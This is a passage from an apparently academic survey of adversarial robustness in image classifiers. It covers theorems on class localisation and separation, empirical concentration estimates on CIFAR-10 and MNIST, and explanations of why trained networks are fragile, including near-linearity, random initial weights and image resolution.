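Pal and colleagues' proof also assumes that all data are more than ε from the edge of the domain. Without this assumption, a point near the edge could be safe without being in the core, because part of its surrounding ball lies outside the domain, where the adversary can't go. But the assumption alone places the data in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^n of the domain's volume. The data are therefore localised whether or not a robust classifier exists, and the theorem improves the bound only by the share of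 the domain that A occupies.

The stated rate is wrong without the assumption. As on the sphere, a classifier that divides the ball at the equator is robust to changes of 0.1 if each class lies more than 0.1 from the equator on its own side. In 3,072 dimensions, each class can then fill about 10^−8 of the ball, far more than 10^−133.

A weaker requirement still applies to images in a cube, where many pixels are at the edge of their range. By the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, if a label covers at most half of the cube, the inputs with that label that are safe from ℓ2 changes of 1.74 fill at most about 1/150,000 of the cube. For a class to be classified robustly, nearly all of its probability must lie in a set that small. This is a mild requirement in 3,072 dimensions, as the slightly shrunken cubes showed.

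### Why small volume is not enough

Localisation doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, and then even an accurate classifier may be impossible. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. Each class k must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set S_k, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove that, under this condition, some classifier fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs when an adversary can move each input by up to ε.

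The classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. If an input in S_k is more than 2ε from all the other sets, moving it by at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so it keeps its label.

A robust classifier exists here because the classes are far apart, and the argument doesn't use their volumes. In a high-dimensional cube, classes that are far apart must also have small volumes, but classes with small volumes can still be close together. In another of their examples, set in a cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, one class fills a thin layer around the plane where the first coordinate is zero, and the other fills a thin layer around the plane where the second coordinate is zero. Their classifier fails on at most about 2ε of inputs, or 10% for ε = 0.05. Thinning the layers can make their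 volumes arbitrarily small, but the layers still cross, so inputs near the crossing remain vulnerable.

### A class packed around one point

Pal and colleagues also give an example on the sphere of radius 1, where the earlier theorem by Shafahi and colleagues applies but gives no information. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, measured along the surface, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere.

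The points at distance θ from P form a smaller sphere whose size is proportional to sin^(n−2) θ. The density of the first class is proportional to 1/sin^(n−2) θ, which cancels this factor, so the distance from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The density grows without limit near P, so the density ceiling U is infinite and the bound on the safe share of the class is useless.

Their classifier has its boundary at distance 0.1 from P and labels every input correctly. An adversary who can move inputs by ε succeeds on a packed-class input only if it lies within ε of the boundary, as a fraction ε/0.1 of that class does. Almost none of the other class is vulnerable, because its inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere, and in high dimensions nearly all of them lie about 1.57 from P. If the two classes are equally common, the adversary succeeds on about 5% of all inputs at ε = 0.01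 and 50% at ε = 0.1, where the whole packed class is vulnerable.

The example becomes much stronger if the classifier draws its boundary at distance 0.8 from P. The packed class is then safe from any move shorter than 0.7. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.5, an adversary can succeed only on inputs of the other class within 1.3 of P, which make up less than 10^−49 of that class. The robust error is therefore practically zero, even though the adversary can move an input almost a third of the typical distance between two random points.

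### How far apart image classes are

Whether real classes are this well separated is something we can at least check on samples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four image collections for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They used ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Collection | Typical attack size | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
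|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few bad images. From 73,257 house-number images, Yang and colleagues removed a duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, they found three duplicate pairs and two other very noisy images.

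They also proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after any change of up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, like the earlier classifier for two separated groups of images. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, so the labels would still be correct if an attacker changed every value by 27 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 8 in typical attacks.

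The theorem depends on the distance between whole classes, but the table gives distances only between collected images. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, and any finite collection of distinct images has some positive separation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that if closer pairs exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets. Separation is also fairly easy to achieve in ℓ∞ distance, because two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness steps.

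Still, the measurements undermine one argument for inevitable failure, that the classes in these collections lie too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues note that the measurements agree with studies using optimal transport, a way of matching the inputs of different classes at the lowest total distance. Those studies found that the lower limit on robust error was zero for typical attack sizes.

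### Measuring concentration from samples

Even if the classes are far apart, a classifier that makes errors could face a limit on its robustness. If photographs had concentration of measure, a classifier that got 5% of them wrong would have an error close to nearly every other photograph. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to test this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For an error rate p and a distance ε, they look for a set that contains at least a share p of the images and has as few images as possible within ε of it. If most images are within ε of even that set, no classifier with that error rate can be robust at that distance.

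A computer can't try every possible set, and a search that allowed overly complex sets would give misleading results on a finite sample. For example, it could draw a tiny region around each of 5% of the sampled images, and expanding these regions would take in hardly any other sampled images. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore limit the search to simple shapes. For ℓ∞ distance, the error set is everything outside a limited number of boxes, and for ℓ2 it is a union of balls. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates.

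For the boxes, the search first ranks images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour. It groups the images in the densest areas into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It then adjusts how many images to include until the space outside the boxes contains about the required share of images. Testing on separate images shows how much the set expands.

On CIFAR-10, the search found a set containing 5.9% of the test images that grew to 18.1% when expanded by 8/255. A classifier that erred only on this set would be robustly correct on about 82% of images. An adversarially trained network from 2018 mislabelled 12.7% of ordinary test images and failed on 53% under attack, whereas a set with a similar share of the images, 14.2%, expanded to only 29.2%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3. The best-known robust network failed on 10.7% of digits under attack,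 while the set found for a similar error rate expanded to 8.3%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Their search may have missed a set that expands less than the best one it found, so apart from sampling error, it can only overestimate the minimum expansion.

### Better estimates with half-spaces

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found such sets in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* by searching for a single flat cut instead of a collection of boxes. An attacker who can change each value in an image by up to ε can shift a weighted sum of the values by at most ε times the total absolute weight. A good cut therefore uses a weighted sum that varies a lot between images but has a small total absolute weight.

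Suppose, for example, that a classifier errs only on the darkest 5% of photographs, ranked by average brightness. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can lower a photograph's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only photographs already within 8/255 of the cutoff are at risk.

Prescott and colleagues tested their method on artificial Gaussian data with 784 independent coordinates, for which the exact answer is known. For an error set of 5% and an ℓ∞ change of one standard deviation, the smallest possible expansion contains 25.95% of points. Their method found a set that expanded to 26.4%, whereas the set found with boxes expanded to 89.8%. The improvement was also large on real images:

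| Images and target error rate | ℓ∞ distance | Expansion found with boxes | Expansion found with a half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.2 | 5.89% | 1.52% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 4/255 | 13.66% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

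At 8/255, the half-space for CIFAR-10 contained 5.2% of the test images before expansion, and expanding it added only about one percentage point. The apparent limit for MNIST also nearly vanished, so the robust digit network wasn't close to a limit set by concentration.

This is strong evidence against concentration at these distances. Checking a given half-space only requires counting the new images that fall inside it and inside its expansion, and with 30,000 held-out images the sampling error is about 0.14 percentage points. But the result shows only that a classifier's errors could be arranged so that few other images lie near them. Such a classifier would give the true label everywhere except in the half-space, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any training method could produce it.

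### Errors on ambiguous images

A real classifier's errors don't necessarily form the set that expands least. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. In this example, the error set that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, well away from the other class. Any sensible classifier would get these inputs right and make its mistakes between the clusters.

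To make the search more realistic, Zhang and Evans required the error set to contain images that people find hard to label. They used CIFAR-10H, which has labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. It is 0 when everyone chooses the official label, 1 when another label is equally popular, and 2 when everyone chooses the same other label.

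More than 80% of the test images scored below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks mislabelled had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required the error set to average at least 0.17. This requirement lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82% for classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The best network at the time reached 66%.

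The true limit under Zhang and Evans's condition could be higher than the 82% they describe as the most one can hope for. The search found one suitable error set and may have missed others that expand less, as the box search did.

Ambiguous images also explain only a small part of the failures. Zhang and Evans let one robust network decline to answer on the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the largest gain possible from removing so few images. The network still failed on almost 40% of the remaining images, whose labels were clearer.

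### The volume of image classes

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied how localised image classes are and how this changes with resolution, neither of which the earlier measurements show. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, treating each generator as a class. They shrank the images to several resolutions, which changed the number of dimensions but kept the content the same.

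For each class, they drew the smallest box that contained all of its images, with sides along the class's principal components. These are the perpendicular directions obtained by taking the direction of greatest variation first, then the greatest remaining variation, and so on. They report the localisation rate

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

The volume is therefore e^(−λn), and the typical side, meaning the geometric mean of all the sides, is e^(−λ) in units of the full pixel range. For the seed photographs, the average rate rises from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical side falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The table gives the rates with typical sides in brackets:

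| Images | Average class, 32 by 32 | Average class, 96 by 96 | All classes together, 32 by 32 | All classes together, 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 (0.45) | 2.91 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.65) | 2.31 (0.10) |
| Food | 0.82 (0.44) | 2.27 (0.10) | 0.65 (0.52) | 1.86 (0.16) |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 (0.28) | 2.70 (0.07) | 1.17 (0.31) | 2.46 (0.09) |

The trend probably arises because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, so the data vary very little along most of the added directions.

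With sides this short, the cube theorem gives no information. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) has a density ceiling U of at least e^(λn). If the mean squared change per value is γ, the theorem's exponential factor is e^(−πγn), so U times this factor is at least e^(n(λ − πγ)). In such high dimensions, the bound is useful only if γ is greater than about λ/π. This means changing each value by about half of the pixel range at λ = 0.80, and by about 96% of it at λ = 2.91. The attacks in the same study typically needed changes of only 0.1% to 1%.

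### How far to trust the volumes

The seed collection has only 300 photographs per class, while a 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. A box fitted to 300 points has zero volume, because the points vary in at most 299 directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered copies of each seed photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. As a result, the box's length in most directions depends on these alterations rather than on how seeds naturally vary. The researchers describe the copies as a "numerical device", not an attempt to sample the true distribution.

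Even 30,000 independent images would be barely enough. If they came from a Gaussian distribution in 27,648 dimensions, random matrix theory implies that the typical side of the fitted box would be about a third too short. In 3,072 dimensions, the error would be only about 3%. This effect alone could account for nearly 0.4 of the 2.1 rise in λ for the seed photographs, and using altered copies of 300 originals probably makes it worse. A new image would also fall outside the box in at least 1.8 of the 27,648 directions on average.

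Boxes also have a bias in the opposite direction, because a class may fill only a small part of its box. The smallest set that contains most of the class could therefore have a far smaller volume than the box.

These problems make the exact rates and the size of the trend uncertain, but they hardly affect the conclusion about the cube theorem. For changes of 8/255, the bound already fails at a side of about 0.997, and the measured sides are so far below this that no plausible correction would make the bound hold.

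The volumes give little information about whether the classes are far apart. Much of the localisation is common to all classes. For AI-generated pictures at 96 by 96, a box around the entire collection has a rate of 2.46, compared with 2.70 for an average class. Boxes with tiny volumes can overlap, as the crossing layers do. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't test whether the classes are separated, which they consider generally intractable for real image distributions. Their attacks became easier as resolution increased, even though the classes became more localised.

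### Existence and learning

The theorems therefore don't rule out robust classifiers for image data like these. But none of this work shows that training will find one, and Pal and colleagues stress that their result gives no general method for building one.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows how large the gap can be between the existence of a robust classifier and the ability to learn one. In its example, every coordinate except the last is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label, also +1 or −1, is a fixed but arbitrary function of these coordinates. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

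An accurate classifier is easy to learn because the sign of the last coordinate always gives the right label. But an adversary can remove this information by moving the input a distance of δ. There is also a robust classifier, which rounds the other coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the label. It works for any change smaller than 1. The data meet even the strictest conditions for a robust classifier, because they occupy a finite number of points and inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart.

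The difficulty is learning the table of labels. With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. For any other combination, the training data contain no information about the label once the adversary has erased the last coordinate. No learning method can therefore exceed about 50.6% robust accuracy, averaged over all possible label functions.

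Prach and Lampert also prove that a robust classifier can be learned from enough data whenever one exists. If a classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of δ to inputs in a d-dimensional cube, 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough to learn one with at least 99% robust accuracy on average for changes of δ/2. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, that is about 10^4625 examples. This is a very loose upper limit, because real images are far more regular than arbitrary tables of labels. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved robust performance.

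## Why trained networks fail near their inputs when geometry does not force it

A robust classifier for photographs seems possible, but ordinary training produces networks that fail after tiny changes to ordinary images. If the data don't force these failures, part of the cause must be the networks and how training sets their weights. Before most of the geometric theorems appeared, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions.

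### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the n input values. As with the half-spaces that Prescott and colleagues used, an attacker who may change each value by at most ε can shift this sum by ε times the total absolute weight. Raising the values that have positive weights and lowering the rest increases the score by

nε × (mean absolute weight)

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, changing each value by one of the 255 brightness steps, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the score by about 1.2. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.02.

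Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read such digits easily because nearly every pixel was originally close to black or white. The same attack, using the gradient in place of the weights, made a neural network mislabel 89.4% of digits. Training the network with random noise of the same size barely helped. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another.

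A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, though neural networks are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose components like ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

The distance to an adversarial example depends on both the weights and the gap between the scores. Suppose the score for the correct label exceeds the score for another label by g, and let v be the difference between the two scores' weights. For linear scores, Bastounis and colleagues derive the smallest input change that closes the gap. In ℓ∞ distance it is g divided by the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and in ℓ2 distance it is g divided by the length of v. For small input changes in a smooth network, the difference between the scores' gradients takes the place of v. Large gradients therefore make a network vulnerable only when they are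 large relative to the gap. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both the gradients and the gap ten times larger, so the distance stays the same.

The linear sum doesn't by itself make high-dimensional classifiers fragile either. An image's average brightness, for example, can change by at most ε however large n is, because each pixel's weight is only 1/n. Fragility grows with n only if the weights shrink more slowly than 1/n and the gap doesn't grow to match.

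Unlike linear classifiers, deep networks can be constant around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. But as Goodfellow and colleagues note, ordinary training doesn't require this. It rewards a network for labelling the training images correctly, regardless of its outputs on nearby inputs.

### Why gradients grow with image size

How fast the weights shrink depends largely on their starting values. Before training, the software gives each weight a small random value, usually with a variance proportional to 1/n for a neuron with n inputs, which keeps signals at about the same strength from one layer to the next. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) used this to correct Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that the effect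 of an attack grows in proportion to n. With weights of this size, it grows in proportion to √n.

Suppose a single neuron computes a linear score from n input values between 0 and 1, using independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/n. The score's typical size is at most 1, regardless of n. An attack that changes every value by one brightness step moves the score by about 0.17 for a 32 by 32 colour image and by about 1.39 for a 256 by 256 one. At the larger size, this invisible change is usually enough to reverse the score's sign.

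Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for a wide range of untrained ReLU networks, including convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The gradient for one input value is the sum, over all paths from that value to the output, of the product of the weights along each path. Larger networks have more paths, but their initial weights are smaller by just enough to compensate. As a result, the ℓ2 length of a score's gradient does not depend on the number of inputs or the arrangement of the layers.

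A constant gradient length means the ℓ2 distance to the boundary stays roughly constant as images get larger. But the length of an image grows as √n, so the distance shrinks relative to the image. The proof assumes that each ReLU outputs zero for half of its inputs, independently of the weights, and that weights in different layers are independent. These assumptions are reasonable before training, but training makes the weights depend on each other.

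The researchers therefore checked whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at all four sizes, but the sum of the absolute values in the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and attacks succeeded more often on larger images. The dependence on size was essentially the same when they instead shrank 256 by 256 ImageNet photographs.

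The growth isn't inevitable, because penalising large gradients or training on adversarial examples weakened it. Strong enough regularisation eliminated it, at about the point where accuracy on unaltered images began to fall. Starting with much smaller weights is harder in a deep network, since the signal can fade before it reaches the output.

During training, the gradients shrank at the training images but grew at the test images, and the gap increased with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks may fall back towards the gradients they had before training. This may explain why a theory of untrained networks predicts trained ones so well.

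### Random networks are nearly linear

Large gradients don't prove that an adversarial example exists, because the gradient could change direction or vanish a short distance away. Several proofs rule out such changes for networks with random weights.

The simplest case is a linear score with random weights and no added constant. Its boundary is a flat surface through the origin with a random orientation. The distance from an input x to this boundary is typically the length of x divided by √n, as with a random point's height above the equator. For n = 3,072, that is about 1.8% of the input's length. This result requires no assumption about how the data are spread, because the input is fixed and only the weights are random. The concentration theorems instead assume random inputs and allow any classifier.

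In 2020, Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved a similar result for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single step along the gradient is enough for networks with one hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers more kinds of neurons and shows that, with one hidden layer, the necessary change becomes negligible relative to the input as the network's width and input dimension grow.

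The proofs work by showing that the network is almost linear around the input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use three facts, each of which holds with high probability for a random convolutional network that decides between two labels by the sign of its score:

1. The score at the input x is between −a and a, for some constant a.
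2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C, for some constant C.
3. Within distance 2a/C of x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse the score's sign. The constants a and C depend on the design of the network but not on the size of the image. If most of the image's values are not close to zero, this distance is again on the order of the image's length divided by √n, which improves on the earlier result for random convolutional networks. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much, and it covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

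Not every random network is fragile. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so small changes to the input have almost no effect. Random networks also have no defined correct answers, so the theorems describe sensitivity to input changes rather than errors.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer some evidence that they do at very small distances. On CIFAR-10, for a given loss of accuracy, training against a single gradient step protected networks about as well as training against attacks of several steps. We would expect this if the gradient hardly changed over the distance of an attack.

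### Directions that the data never use

Training may leave part of a network's random initial weights unchanged. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, assuming that all the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. Let s be the number of independent directions at right angles to this subspace, so the data vary in at most n − s directions.

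A hidden neuron responds to a weighted sum of the input values. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore changes the neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs. Because every training input lies in the subspace, so does every change to the weights. The component of the weights at right angles to the subspace keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts. This component doesn't affect the network's score on the data, but it does as soon as an attacker moves an input out of the subspace.

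Melamed and colleagues proved that, with standard initial weights, the part of the score's gradient in the unused directions almost certainly has a length of at least

√(as/(2n))

where a is now the share of hidden neurons that are active (not outputting zero) for the input. The length is also at most twice this value. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger s is and the steeper the score becomes in the unused directions.

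By their measurements, 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10 photographs. If the photographs varied only in those directions, the other 2,856 would be unused, so s would be 2,856. With half of the neurons active, the gradient's length in the unused directions would be between 0.48 and 0.96, about the same as in an untrained network.

They also proved that an adversarial change exists, and that the same direction works for every input in the subspace that has a given label. The attacker adds the leftover weights of the neurons that push towards the other label and subtracts those of the neurons that push towards the current one. Only the length of the step depends on the input. It is at most

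8√2 × (size of the score) × (1/c) × √(n/s)

where c is the share of hidden neurons that are active and push towards the other label. The score is small for the training inputs that the network classifies least confidently, because training practically stops once even these have a score on the order of (log n)². For large n, this is far less than √n, the length of an input whose values are about 1.

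The guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. It requires s to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n) for a network with m hidden neurons, which allows at most eight hidden neurons in the CIFAR-10 example. Even then, if c is a quarter, the guaranteed step is up to 47 times the score, compared with an input length √n of only about 55. The gradient suggests that a step of about 1.5 times the score would be enough, so the proof is probably very loose. Melamed and colleagues describe the requirement on s as a limitation of their technique.

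A classifier can avoid this weakness by first replacing each input with the nearest point in the subspace, much as Fawzi and colleagues did with generated images. If the classes are also far apart within the subspace, the classifier can be robust to every small change. A robust classifier is therefore possible when the data have low dimension, even though the low dimension makes ordinary training produce a fragile one.

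### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover random weights are the problem, making them smaller should help. Melamed and colleagues showed that dividing the standard initial weights by √(2n), or about 78 for n = 3,072, limits the gradient in the unused directions to 1/√n. Reducing a score of 1 to zero by moving in those directions would then require a step about as long as a typical input.

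Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. It adds to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The training data counteract this shrinkage only in the subspace, so after T steps the leftover weights in the unused directions have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes about 87,000 steps to shrink them by a factor of 78.

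In a test on a three-layer network using MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, dividing the first layer's initial weights by larger factors increased the distance to an adversarial example, both for attacks limited to the unused directions and for unrestricted attacks. It made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace.

Leftover weights are unlikely to explain all the fragility of image classifiers. Photographs lie only approximately in a low-dimensional subspace, so even the directions in which they hardly vary provide some training signal. Weight decay is also already common, and networks trained with it remain easy to fool. Melamed and colleagues pose the open problem of whether the theorem extends from flat subspaces to curved surfaces.

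The learned part of the weights can be fragile too. Melamed and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Vardi, Yehudai and Ohad Shamir about training inputs nearly at right angles to each other. If training continues indefinitely on such inputs, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can converge only to solutions in which a small change flips the label of every training input. That theorem holds only for a strictly limited number of training inputs, whereas the subspace theorem holds for any number.

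### Enlarged digits

To separate the number of dimensions from the difficulty of the task, Shafahi and colleagues added dimensions to MNIST digits without adding information. They replaced each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit grows from 784 values to 3,136, and with b = 4, to 12,544.

They proved that enlarging the digits changes the best possible robustness only in scale. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on at least a share p of a class at ℓ2 distance ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on at least that share at distance bε. The converse is also true.

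When each pixel of a digit image is enlarged into a b-by-b block, an attacker can enlarge a change to the image in the same way, which multiplies the change's length by b. A defender can average each block and give the result to a classifier for the original digits. Averaging divides the length of any change by at least b, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The enlarged digits are also b times as long, so the limit on robustness is the same relative to the length of the image.

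Without adversarial training, classifiers lost this robustness and became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. Since the limit on the best classifier's robustness had only changed in scale, Shafahi and colleagues blame the training process for the drop.

A linear score shows how this can happen. Suppose each value of an enlarged digit has an independent random weight with variance 1/(b²n), where n is the number of values in the original. All b² weights in a block multiply the same pixel value, so only their sum affects the score of an unaltered digit. That sum has variance 1/n, the same as a single weight in the original network. But an attacker can change each copy of a pixel separately, and the absolute values of all the weights add up to about 0.8b√n, b times the total for the original digits.

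Training a linear score doesn't remove the excess. Because the copies of a pixel are equal in every training image, gradient descent changes all the weights in a block by the same amount, and the initial differences between them remain. These differences lie in directions where the training images have no component, which make up 15 of every 16 directions when b = 4. Convolutional layers share weights between positions, so this calculation doesn't directly apply to them.

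With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the classifiers doubled each time the digits' sides doubled, which shows that the training eliminated the penalty for extra dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues suspect from this doubling, and from a sharp drop in robustness beyond a certain distance, that these classifiers were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because any classifier that averages the blocks first will show it, even if its robustness on the original digits is far below the limit.

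The same study compared two tasks of different difficulty in almost the same number of dimensions. Each MNIST digit, enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, has 3,136 values, and each CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. The photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of photograph classifiers partly to photographs being more spread out than digits, which lowers their maximum density. But their cube theorem gives no useful limit for classes as localised as real images, so it can't confirm this explanation. A simpler explanation is that photographs from different classes differ less than digits from different classes do. Yang and colleagues found that the closest digits with different labels were more than three times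 as far apart in ℓ∞ distance as the closest photographs with different labels.

### The same photographs at four resolutions

Real photographs gain detail as their resolution increases, unlike digits enlarged by repeating pixels. In the largest experiment on this question, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on their collections of seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. They combined four network designs with four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Each network had no defence or used adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. They trained and attacked each network at a single resolution.

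The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed. The error recorded for each network was the mean squared error, over all the values in an image, that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. This error generally fell as resolution rose. For food and AI-generated pictures, it was lower at 400 by 400 than at 64 by 64 for all 32 combinations of network design and defence. It would have stayed constant if higher resolution only repeated pixels and robustness scaled with the image as it does for the best classifier.

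The table lists ℓ2 distances, calculated by multiplying the mean squared error by the number of values and taking the square root. They are for seed photographs and an undefended network based on CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its output. The last column gives the distances that rescaling alone would produce, starting from 64 by 64.

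| Resolution | Mean squared error | ℓ2 distance | ℓ2 distance under pure rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 1.74 × 10^−6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 128 by 128 | 9.02 × 10^−7 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 256 by 256 | 3.66 × 10^−7 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 400 by 400 | 1.73 × 10^−7 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The mean squared error falls tenfold, but the ℓ2 distance roughly doubles. A larger image has more values to change, so smaller changes to each can add up to a larger distance. Pure rescaling would have increased the distance 6.25-fold, the ratio of 400 to 64, so the attack is about 3.2 times smaller relative to the image.

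The typical change per value is extremely small, falling from about a third of a brightness step to about a tenth. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the altered image would round away much of the attack.

CLIP is also an awkward test of input dimension, because its encoder accepts only 224 by 224 images. The software resizes every picture to that size, so a growing number of network inputs can't explain the trend across the four resolutions. One possible explanation is that enlarging a 64 by 64 picture limits an attacker to coarse patterns, while larger pictures can carry finer ones. The distances in the table are correct only if the researchers measured the error before resizing. If they measured it afterwards, the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.16, which is still a 3.2-fold decline.

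The other two collections allow a comparison across all four undefended designs. This table shows the ℓ2 distance at 400 by 400 divided by the distance at 64 by 64:

| Network | Food photographs | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Pure rescaling predicts a ratio of 6.25 in every case. The theory of untrained networks predicts a ratio of about 1, because it implies a constant ℓ2 distance. The measured ratios are much closer to 1, but their wide spread shows that image size alone doesn't determine them. For two of the networks on AI-generated pictures, the absolute distance fell. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that networks rely on weaker cues to identify which generator made a picture.

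An attack aimed at a particular wrong label had to change the input somewhat more than one that accepted any wrong label. Against the most robust network for each collection and resolution, its mean squared error was on average 2.2 to 3.9 times as high, which corresponds to an ℓ2 distance 1.5 to 2 times as long. The paper's theorem on targeted attacks predicts that the ratio approaches 1 as the dimension grows. The ratio mostly declined with resolution for seeds and food, but for AI-generated pictures it was higher at 400 by 400 than at 64 by 64.

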